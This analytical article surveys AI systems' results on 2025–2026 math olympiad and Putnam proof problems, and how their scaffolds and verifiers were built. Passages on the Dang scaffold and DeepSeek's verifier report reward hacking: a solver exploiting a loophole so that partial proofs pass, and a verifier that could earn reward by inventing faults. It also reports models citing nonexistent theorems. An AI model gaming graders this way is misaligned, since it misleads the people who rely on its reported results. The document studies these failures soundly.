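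ByteDance used more computing time than these hours suggest, because it widened the parallel search to finish sooner. It allowed each problem up to the equivalent of 20 days on one Nvidia H20, a chip for running AI models. If Problem 1 used that whole allowance in 16.5 hours, about 29 chips were working on it at once.

### A fresh test at the Putnam

The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 was a better test of the new systems. The annual North American exam has twelve problems, split between two three-hour sessions, with A1 to A6 in the morning and B1 to B6 in the afternoon. Like the IMO, it requires proofs, but it covers university subjects such as calculus and linear algebra.

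Axiom, a start-up then a few months old, entered its system AxiomProver. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company each set of problems after that session had begun. AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the remaining four over the following days. Published solutions are very unlikely to have helped it with the first eight. ByteDance reported eleven solutions by 19 December. Its model is very unlikely to have trained on such a recent exam, but solutions may have been public by the time it ran.

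Less is known about Axiom's method. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the page that holds its proofs, describes several cooperating agents. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that users give the tool a problem in ordinary language and it writes the Lean statement itself. If it did so at the Putnam, Axiom did not need the human translation that ByteDance and Harmonic had relied on, but someone would still have to check that the machine translated correctly. The system also depends on checking Lean code in bulk. Xin's *AXLE* (2026) describes the cloud service used for the Putnam result. The service had handled over 500 million requests by June 2026.

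Both firms published a solving time for each problem. The table converts Axiom's minutes to hours.

| Problem | Seed-Prover 1.5 (hours) | AxiomProver (hours) | AxiomProver finished by the end of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| A2 | 0.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| A3 | 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| A4 | 4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| A5 | Not solved | 8.6 | No |
| A6 | 4 | 4.3 | No |
| B1 | 9 | 4.5 | Yes |
| B2 | 6 | 1.1 | Yes |
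| B3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| B4 | 2 | 1.9 | No |
| B5 | 4 | 5.9 | Yes |
| B6 | 3 | 8.2 | No |

Seed-Prover 1.5 was faster on seven of the eleven problems that both systems solved, but a few of the differences are small enough to come from rounding. The comparison is also weak because the companies reported their computing use in different units. ByteDance allowed up to 40 chip-days per problem, and using all of them in nine hours would have needed more than 100 chips. Axiom reported that its models processed about 250,000 to 21 million tokens (word fragments) per problem, which can't be converted into chip-days.

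Axiom's reported times are also hard to reconcile with its own account. It lists B1 and B5 among the problems solved by the end of the exam, but gives times of 4.5 and 5.9 hours for them, longer than the three-hour afternoon session. These times may be totals for work done in parallel, or they may come from a later run. Lean can confirm that the proofs are correct, but not when or how quickly a system found them.

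AxiomProver took longest on A5, the one problem that Seed-Prover 1.5 missed. The problem is to find which patterns of rises and falls occur in the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians found the same basic idea as AxiomProver and could sketch it in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines. Combinatorics still took a lot of work to formalise, though AxiomProver also solved A3, a combinatorial game that its developers had thought it could not solve.

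Geometry had become less of an exception. Problem B1 was to prove that every point of a plane has the same colour, given a rule about the centres of circles. AxiomProver, which has no geometry engine, proved it entirely in Lean. ByteDance also reported a Lean proof, although it took its system nine hours. In the discussion *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Myers suggested that such problems are a good test of whether a system can work in parts of mathematics where Lean's library is thin.

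### Too soon to copy July, but not the work before it

ByteDance was running its search before OpenAI or Google had announced anything. Harmonic retrained its model during the contest and had already tried the technique on other hard problems. Neither could have built its system in the days after 19 July, so both developed their systems in parallel with OpenAI and Google. Harmonic's later announcement does not mean it finished later, because the IMO had asked cooperating companies to wait until 28 July.

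Harmonic is a better example of what a small team can do than ByteDance, which is one of the world's largest technology companies. Harmonic's report has 23 authors, and the company reached roughly the same score as OpenAI and Google in the same month, although it may have used much more time per problem and had people translate the statements. Aristotle began as a pretrained language model, and Lean and its library are free, so a small firm could concentrate on search and reinforcement learning. Lean supplied the reward, whereas OpenAI had needed new techniques to reward proofs written in prose.

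Achim and colleagues described the many similarities between their system and Seed-Prover as "convergent evolution". Both systems break problems into lemmas, reuse the proved ones, combine informal reasoning with Lean's feedback and send geometry problems to a separate engine. Since one system writes whole proofs and the other searches step by step, the similarities suggest that several approaches reached the same level of performance.

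However, both teams had Google's earlier work to draw on. Both cite AlphaProof, and their geometry engines share AlphaGeometry's general design. In July 2024, Google had shown that reinforcement learning in Lean could nearly reach a gold-medal score, and had outlined the approach. ByteDance and Harmonic followed a year later, with plenty of opportunity to imitate it.

The Putnam results could more easily have come from imitating July's work. ByteDance had five months to learn from others, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes using recent progress in natural-language proof. Axiom had not yet published a technical report when it released its proofs, so outsiders could not tell how much it had borrowed.

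By 20 January 2026 Numina, which develops open tools for AI mathematics, had matched Axiom's score without training a model. It built a scaffold around general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and proved all twelve Putnam problems in Lean, as Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*. Myers asked whether people had adjusted the system after seeing its results on the problems, which would make the result closer to a collaboration. Junqi Liu replied that the agent itself had chosen how to divide up the hardest problem, A5, and that the team had calculated the budgets only after the proofs were finished. He did not say whether the team had fixed the system before the exam, and the problems had been public for more than six weeks.

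## What models already on sale could do

Numina matched Axiom's score with models that anyone could rent. Perhaps the models on sale in July 2025 could also have won gold at the IMO with the right scaffold. If so, very little had to spread from OpenAI and Google, because everyone else already had access to capable models and only needed a scaffold. Several groups have tested models on the 2025 problems and similar ones, and their results support part of this claim.

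### MathArena's test on the 2025 problems

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes MathArena's test of models on the USAMO problems of March 2025, in which the best model available before the contest scored just under 5%. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six models on the IMO problems: three from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, and an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

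The test gave the models considerable help. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs, judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner as its answer. MathArena ran this procedure four times and averaged the scores, so each figure below is based on 128 proofs per problem. Expert graders wrote a marking scheme to resemble the official one, and two of them marked each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it.

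| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Problem 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Problem 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
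| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost of one attempt at all six | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

Bronze required 19 points, and no model reached it. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so the best score from a model already on sale was Gemini's 13.3. The models scored almost nothing on Problems 2 and 6, which carry a third of the marks. They also did badly on Problem 1, the easiest of the six for people. Even someone who knew in advance which model to use for each problem would have averaged only 19.7 points, barely enough for bronze.

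Many of Grok 4's answers were little more than a final result. When Gemini could not find a proof, it often cited nonexistent theorems, though less often than on the USAMO problems.

One grader also looked at some of the proofs from before the tournaments. Many were very weak, and the grader estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection step. This is one person's impression of a sample, but if it is roughly right, choosing among 32 attempts raised the scores more than four months of new models had since the USAMO. It also suggests that models on sale could sometimes produce a good proof but rarely did so on any given try. A better scaffold should help most in that situation.

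### Huang and Yang's scaffold

In July 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, a computer scientist at UCLA, claimed that a scaffold could take Gemini 2.5 Pro all the way to gold. The current version of their paper, Huang and Yang (2025), *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describes a procedure in which one model plays every part:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour above the final answer and tell it to report partial results honestly if it cannot finish.
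2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens thinking about a single request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. A second request gives it a second budget.
3. **Verification.** The model now acts as an IMO grader. It checks the solution step by step and lists the faults in a "bug report", without trying to repair them. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof, while a justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument.
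4. **Review.** In an optional step, the model rereads the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. **Correction.** The model revises the solution and sends it back for verification. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as an author might respond to a referee.
6. **Acceptance.** The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

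The whole procedure then repeats until it produces an accepted solution. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

The five-pass rule works well against random mistakes by the verifier. If the verifier missed a given error 30% of the time and each check were independent, it would miss the error five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But the same model reads the same text each time, so if it cannot identify the flaw in a step, further checks will not help much.

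The first two versions of the paper reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved Problems 1 to 5, with hints on Problems 1 and 2. The third version reported solutions to those two problems without hints. The fourth, from October 2025, added Grok 4 and GPT-5, which solved the same five problems without hints. All three models failed Problem 6. Gemini found only the obvious upper bound of 4,048 tiles, and its attempted proof that this was the minimum relied on a false claim about where a tile can be placed.

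Huang and Yang compare these results with MathArena's scores of 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok 4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. They give their own score as about 85.7%, though five perfect solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. Their figure for Grok 4 is also higher than the 12% (5.0 points) in MathArena's paper. They took it from MathArena's website, which may reflect a later run. Neither discrepancy changes the size of the improvement much.

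### Objections to the result

Huang and Yang ran their system after the contest, which raises the question of whether the models had trained on its solutions. They say Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 could not have, because both were released before the IMO. GPT-5 might have, but they argue that this would have raised MathArena's score for GPT-5 as well as their own. That argument supports the comparison between the two scores better than it supports their own score. Even the comparison may be skewed, since a scaffold may be better than a single request at drawing out a partly memorized solution.

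The age of the models also does not rule out help from the experimenters' hindsight. Huang and Yang could rerun the system until it succeeded on problems they knew other systems had solved, and they do not say how many runs each solution took. They had been using their verifier since well before the contest, so they are less likely to have designed it around these six problems.

The prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2, the two problems on which Gemini had scored lowest in MathArena's test, apart from Problem 6. Huang and Yang argue that such general hints only narrow the search, and they report that the same code later solved both problems without the hints, using more computation. This is a good reply to the charge that people supplied the key idea, but the extra computation confirms that choosing a method was part of solving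 the problems, and the hints helped with that.

No independent grader marked the IMO solutions, but Huang and Yang published every proof in full, as OpenAI had, so anyone could check them. Better evidence came from the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which took place after they had released their code. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had its own experts grade the proofs. Gemini scored 94.5% with the code, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, enough for 92nd.

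The IMC result shows that the scaffold also works on problems its designers had not already seen. It is weaker evidence of how the scaffold does on very hard problems, because Gemini could already earn more than half the marks without the scaffold.

### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

The 2025 IMO was also a poor test of whether models could solve very hard problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale that starts at 5. He gave the first five problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 a 50, which he calls "brutal". Epoch AI used these ratings to explain why observers had learned so little about progress from the contest.

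A normal IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five were rated 25 or below for difficulty and the sixth was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. A system that could barely solve problems rated 25 would score 35 points in 2025, the same as a much stronger system that failed only on the hardest problems. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 by May 2025, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40.

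Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that none required a new kind of reasoning. Problem 3, the hardest of the five, concerns a function whose values satisfy a divisibility condition. The language models took the same approach as people, starting with the natural step of substituting prime numbers into the condition, from which most of the solution follows.

Problem 1 was an exception. It asks how a set of lines can cover a triangle of points, and a person can see at a glance that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. OpenAI's and Google's models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this. Epoch AI attributes the difficulty to a lack of spatial intuition, and guesses that the models needed more thinking time to work around it.

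Epoch AI is probably right that the contest could not rank the strongest systems. Its argument that existing models could already solve the five problems is weaker, because it relies on Chen's ratings, which measure how hard problems are for people. In MathArena's test, Gemini averaged 5 points out of 7 on the problem rated 25, but only 1 point on the one rated 5 and 0 on the one rated 20. So a model that can solve problems rated 30 in one style may still fail much easier ones in another.

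Epoch AI concedes that the gold medals showed a real gain in reliability. OpenAI and Google each submitted one solution per problem, and each had five solutions without logical gaps. A model that solves each of five problems half the time will solve all five in one sitting only about 3% of the time. To solve all five nine times in ten, it must solve each about 98% of the time. This calculation applies only if the companies submitted the results of a single sitting, which outsiders cannot confirm.

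Epoch AI thought this reliability might matter in other fields where experts can recognise good work but no program can check it. Later evidence from mathematics is mixed. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena describes one of its more recent tests, which asks models to prove false statements adapted from the abstracts of new research papers. A model does well if its answer points out that the statement is false or states that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, scored 95.2% on that year's USAMO but only 37.7% on this test. Its successor, GPT-5.5, reached 71.7%, and many other models scored below 20%.

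### A harder test and a cheaper scaffold

On the 2025 IMO problems, Huang and Yang's scaffold did as well as Google's gold-medal system. It did worse on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark from the Google DeepMind team behind the gold-medal system. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the set has 30 problems that simulate complete IMO papers, up to the hardest level. Google's system scored 65%. The scaffold, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 24% when experts graded it and cost over $300 a problem.

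*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and investigates what went wrong. In the benchmark team's evaluation, for each of 28 of the 30 problems, the scaffold's verifier gave a solution full marks five times, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. So the main fault was that the verifier accepted wrong solutions.

Dang and colleagues found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the verifier's instructions. The verifier's task is to check whether each step is justified, so a correct proof of only part of the problem could pass. In one accepted solution, the solver wrote, as instructed, that it had not found a complete solution and had proved only two partial results.

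They also describe a more general failure, which they call a "cognitive well". The solver keeps revising its proof until the grader finds no more errors, but the central idea is still wrong. To prevent this, their scaffold takes doubtful claims out of the proof and tests them separately.

The scaffold begins with four candidate proofs and a strict grader. If a proof gets full marks in three independent checks, the scaffold accepts it. Otherwise, the model identifies the unproved claims that the best attempts depend on. If an attempt assumes, for example, that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, the scaffold asks one fresh copy of the model to prove this and another to disprove it. Neither copy sees the original proof, so its plausible wording cannot influence them. The scaffold then gives whatever they prove to every solver in the next round except one, which starts afresh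 in case the others are all on the wrong track. For hard problems, the scaffold can run the whole procedure twice and have the model choose between the two results.

The table shows scores on the advanced set as Dang and colleagues report them.

| Model | Scaffold or system | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Huang and Yang | 24% | Over $300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dang and colleagues | 55% | About $40 |
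| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dang and colleagues | 66.7% | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Dang and colleagues | 85.7% | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dang and colleagues | 87.6% | About $9 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's own, with a trained verifier | 61.9% | About $3,000 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | Google's own | 65% | Unknown |

The $40 figure follows from their estimate that ten runs of the whole set with Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost over $12,000. An automatic grader with access to reference solutions produced most of the scores for their scaffold. Human experts, including IMO medallists, also graded one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro without knowing the automatic scores. Their grades largely agreed with those scores.

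Much of the improvement came from testing claims separately. When Dang and colleagues removed that step and let Gemini 2.5 Pro use up to about 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full scaffold used on the hardest problem, the score fell from 55% to 34.3%. Their strict grader also helped. It wrongly passed 17% of bad proofs, compared with 32% for the benchmark's automatic grader, but it also rejected 26% of good ones, compared with 6%. Those extra rejections matter less because they only lead to another round of work, whereas accepting a bad proof ends the search.

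The best scores in the table come from models released after Google DeepMind published the benchmark in November 2025, and those models may have trained on its problems. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result matters more for the claim about latent ability, because that model was on sale before the 2025 IMO. With a good enough scaffold, it came within about ten percentage points of the system that won gold. A public product therefore already had much of the ability, but the scaffold needed to use it appeared only in February 2026, seven months after the announcements. The earlier scaffold, available within days, was enough for the moderate problems of 2025 but failed on harder ones.

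Better models still made a large difference. With the same scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than 30 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a lower cost. Scaffolds also work better with some models than others. MathArena tested four on Gemini 3 Flash, a small, cheap model, using problems with short answers. Huang and Yang's scaffold brought modest gains that soon levelled off, and DeepSeek's did poorly, although it had worked well with DeepSeek's own models.

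### Later models from other large developers

A model that needs a customer-built scaffold to reach gold level is not yet a gold-level product. MathArena's later tests give some idea of when models reached that level without one, although those tests use contests other than the IMO.

The first strong result with official graders still involved a scaffold. The organisers of the December 2025 Putnam exam agreed to mark six sets of AI-written solutions with the same graders and marking schemes as the students' papers. The graders knew the solutions came from AI systems, but not which ones. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in the scaffold from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. MathArena corrected the submissions' formatting but did not change the mathematics.

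MathArena tested models without scaffolds on the March 2026 USAMO and averaged their scores over four attempts at each problem. Three language models marked each proof against a detailed scheme, and the lowest mark counted. If their marks differed by more than a point or two, they read each other's reasons and marked the proof again. MathArena's staff then reviewed the solutions by hand. The last column converts the scores to the IMO's 42-point scale, on which the gold threshold was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

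| Model | Developer | Score | Out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 95.2% | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 74.4% | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 60.7% | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 51.2% | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 47.0% | 19.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 44.6% | 18.7 |

GPT-5.4 came out in the month of the contest, so it is very unlikely to have been trained on the solutions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April, when the solutions were already public. GPT-5.4's score shows that the wait Wei and Altman announced in July 2025 lasted at most about eight months, at least for a product that matches the old result on a comparable exam. An earlier OpenAI model may have matched it sooner.

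Google's model would have met the 2026 gold threshold but not the 2025 one. No other developer in the table reached either threshold, so by this measure OpenAI and Google, the first two to announce gold-level scores, were still ahead of the rest of the industry in spring 2026. MathArena warns that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably, but the difference between 40 points and 20 is too large to dismiss.

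The evidence is not enough to date olympiad-level performance by models from Anthropic, xAI or Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell well short of that level by itself, but scored 85.7% on the harder IMO-ProofBench set with Dang and colleagues' scaffold. Grok 4 had solved five IMO problems in Huang and Yang's scaffold by October 2025, but no independent grader confirmed the result, and *Beyond Benchmarks* gives no USAMO score for any xAI model. The news site Aigazine reported that Qwen3.5-397B scored below 50% in MathArena's results. MathArena's graders found that its proofs were often too short and left out important details.

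Other claims of gold-level scores depend entirely on grading by language models. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025*, an online leaderboard, lists 35 points for MiniMax M3, from another Chinese developer, on problems whose solutions had long been public. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* used model graders for its test on the 2026 problems. MathArena's own checks show that scores can depend heavily on the grader. Human reviewers and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0% on the USAMO, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%. Gemini also gave its own proofs 85.7%, above the 2025 IMO gold threshold, while the human reviewers gave them 74.4%. LLM Stats takes the lower of two marks, which guards against a single generous grader but not against an error that both graders miss.

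## Open-weight models and their published training methods

A grader that passes bad proofs makes a leaderboard unreliable, and it does more harm in training, because the model learns to write whatever the grader accepts. OpenAI had presumably solved this problem by July 2025 but did not say how. On 27 November 2025 DeepSeek published its own solution and the weights of a model, DeepSeekMath-V2. According to experts whom DeepSeek did not name, the model had solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO. Within six months two other groups had used DeepSeek's models to bring much smaller models to the same score.

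### Why correct answers are a poor reward

Most reasoning models of 2025 were trained in mathematics with a program that checked their short answers against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives two reasons why this method fails for proofs: a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many problems have no short answer to check.

The 2025 IMO has an example of each. Problem 1 asks how many lines in a certain arrangement can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any of three given lines. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. A model that tries small cases and guesses the pattern would earn the full reward without proving anything. Problem 2 asks for a proof that a line touches a circle, so there is no final answer to compare.

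In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between finding correct answers and writing proofs. P1-30B-A3B, a model trained for physics olympiads, correctly answered 69% of a set of short-answer olympiad problems but scored 6% on the advanced proofs of IMO-ProofBench.

DeepSeek found that models trained this way also often accept a wrong proof, even when the flaw is obvious. Such a model can't be used to grade proofs in training, and a scaffold that relies on its checks will accept flawed proofs, as Huang and Yang's did on the harder problems of IMO-ProofBench.

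### Training a verifier

Mathematicians can find mistakes in a proof without having seen a correct solution. DeepSeek aimed to train a model to do the same, because a verifier that needs a reference solution could not check a proof of an unsolved problem.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where competitors post and discuss contest problems. One of its existing models wrote the proofs. The model's first drafts were short and full of errors, so the company had it revise them several times. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

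The verifier was trained on these scores with reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts gave the proof a score of s, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, so giving 0.5 to a proof they scored 0 earns a reward of 0.5. The reward is 0 if the output doesn't follow the required format.

This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the score. A verifier might learn that a certain style of proof is usually wrong, score it 0 and report a fault that isn't there. It would receive full reward, but its report would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

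DeepSeek closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that reads the verifier's report and judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. DeepSeek trained it on reports that experts had marked, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that reports with invented faults earned less. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also supplied these quality marks, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier marks highly.

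### Rewarding the model for admitting mistakes

Once it had a verifier, DeepSeek could train a proof generator using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could use outside criticism, but when it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the verifier easily found faults.

DeepSeek therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, then a report on that proof in the verifier's format, ending with its own score s′. The reward is

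R = F × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, m is the meta-verifier's mark for the generator's report, and F is 1 if the response follows the format and 0 otherwise. The table shows some cases in which the format is correct and the report gets a full mark.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
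| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that produces a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and nothing if it rates the proof as correct. A correct proof receives a much higher reward than an accurately rated failure, so the generator does best by finding and repairing as many faults as possible before answering.

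The formula rewards the generator for giving the more likely verdict rather than for reporting how confident it is. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and otherwise deserves a 0. Scoring it 1 earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, while scoring it 0.5 earns 50%.

In July, OpenAI's Alexander Wei had described how the company's model recognised that it had not solved Problem 6. DeepSeek's reward is one way to train that ability, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI used a similar method.

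### Replacing the human markers

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the old training examples become too easy for the verifier. DeepSeek needed new proofs with reliable scores, but experts take longer to mark harder proofs. It first sped up the marking by giving its experts several verifier reports on each proof. Because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, this suggested a way to do without the experts.

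In the automatic version, the verifier examines each new proof many times and produces a report each time. For each report that lists a fault, the meta-verifier checks the finding several times, and the finding is confirmed if a majority of the checks support it. The proof gets the lowest score in any report if enough of the reports with that score are confirmed. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

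This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. DeepSeek says that the labels agreed well with its experts' judgments in spot checks, but gives no figures. If the verifier never noticed a certain kind of error, every proof with that error would get a score of 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept it. Repeated checks would not prevent this, because they help only with errors that the verifier notices some of the time.

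DeepSeek began each round of training with the verifier, then trained the generator from the verifier's weights. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The final model both writes and checks proofs.

### Searching for a proof

DeepSeekMath-V2 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, which is often too few for a hard olympiad problem. The simplest remedy is to give the model its own proof and self-assessment and ask for a revision. DeepSeek tried this on the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO shortlist, the proposals from which the contest problems are chosen. Proofs improved as the number of attempts rose from one to eight. The proof the model itself rated best out of 32 was also much better than the average, although DeepSeek's verifier again assigned the marks.

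For contests the company ran a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and checks each one 64 times.
2. The scaffold keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring reports that found faults.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which gives up to 512 new proofs.
4. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until some proof passes all 64 checks.

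The first step takes 4,096 checks. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, each later cycle takes about 33,000. This volume of checking could explain the cost of roughly $3,000 per problem that Dang and colleagues reported.

Requiring 64 passes catches faults that Huang and Yang's five passes would miss. If the verifier detects a fault only 5% of the time, and the checks are independent, a proof with that fault passes five checks 77% of the time but passes 64 only about 4% of the time. The search generates hundreds of candidates per cycle, so a few flawed ones could still get through, but this seems to have been uncommon. DeepSeek's experts accepted the proofs that passed every check, and on problems the model failed to solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own work.

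### The contest scores

DeepSeek reported results on three past contests.

| Contest | Share of points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 83.3% (35 of 42) | 1 to 5 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | 1, 2, 4 and 5, with partial credit on 6 |
| Putnam 2024 | 98.3% (118 of 120) | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the last |

The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The results come from the highest-scoring proof for each problem, which "mathematical experts" marked. DeepSeek did not say who the experts were, how many there were, or whether they knew the proofs came from its own model. OpenAI had roughly the same arrangement in July, but said its markers were three former IMO medallists.

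By the time of these three results, solutions to the IMO problems had been online for four months, and those to the other two contests for about a year. DeepSeek took its training problems from a website that covers these contests, and in describing how it chose them, it does not mention removing the ones it later used as tests.

DeepSeek also compared single attempts on 91 unpublished problems at the level of a Chinese national contest. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. Using unpublished problems reduced the risk that the models had seen the solutions in training. However, DeepSeek graded the attempts with its final verifier, which could have favored DeepSeekMath-V2 because only that model had been trained to score well with it.

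Official graders gave a related DeepSeek model 86% on the December 2025 Putnam, which supports DeepSeek's claim better than any of the company's own tests. DeepSeekMath-V2 might also have scored somewhat lower than 118 on a new Putnam, but an open model could clearly write proofs at this level.

### From a specialist to a general model

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model tested on the 2025 Putnam, at the start of December, within days of DeepSeekMath-V2. Its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes it as an experimental variant of the company's general model. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning tasks, penalised long answers less than usual, and added DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method.

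Speciale scored 35 on the 2025 IMO and 102 of 126 on that year's China Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also claimed gold-medal results in two programming contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. Proof training could therefore be part of building a model with wider skills. This makes OpenAI's July claim of a general system easier to believe, although "general" meant little beyond reasoning tasks.

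DeepSeek had two advantages that a small laboratory would lack. It spent more than a tenth as much on training after pre-training as on pre-training itself, which it considered unusually high for an open model. It had also reduced the computation needed to produce long answers. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's model first uses a lighter calculation to select up to 2,048 relevant earlier tokens, then does the full comparison only with those. This saves a lot of computation when a proof attempt runs to 100,000 tokens.

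DeepSeek claimed in its report to have matched the leaders' July olympiad score, but it also wrote that the gap between open and proprietary models seemed to be widening, especially on complex tasks.

### SU-01 and gold with three billion active parameters

DeepSeek's two models have about 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion per token. Few groups can afford to train models this large. In May 2026, Li and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities described SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. An overlapping team had built its starting point, P1-30B-A3B, the physics model that was good at answers and bad at proofs.

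In the first stage of training, SU-01 learned to imitate the output of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which generated solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. For the mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model also checked its solutions and corrected the errors it found. After filtering, 338,000 examples remained, each shorter than 8,192 tokens.

Imitation of this kind can damage a model's existing skills, and the order of the examples affected how much. Li and colleagues measured each example's perplexity, or how surprising it was to the starting model, and trained on the most surprising examples first in each of four passes. In a trial with different data, the model scored 55.8% on the short-answer test after training in this order, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 24.3% when the least surprising examples came first. All three scores were below the 69% it started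 with.

The second stage was 96 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,967 problems with answers that a computer could check. A third stage of 104 steps rewarded complete proofs and added 16,287 problems that a computer could not check by the final answer. In this stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 marked each mathematical solution right or wrong.

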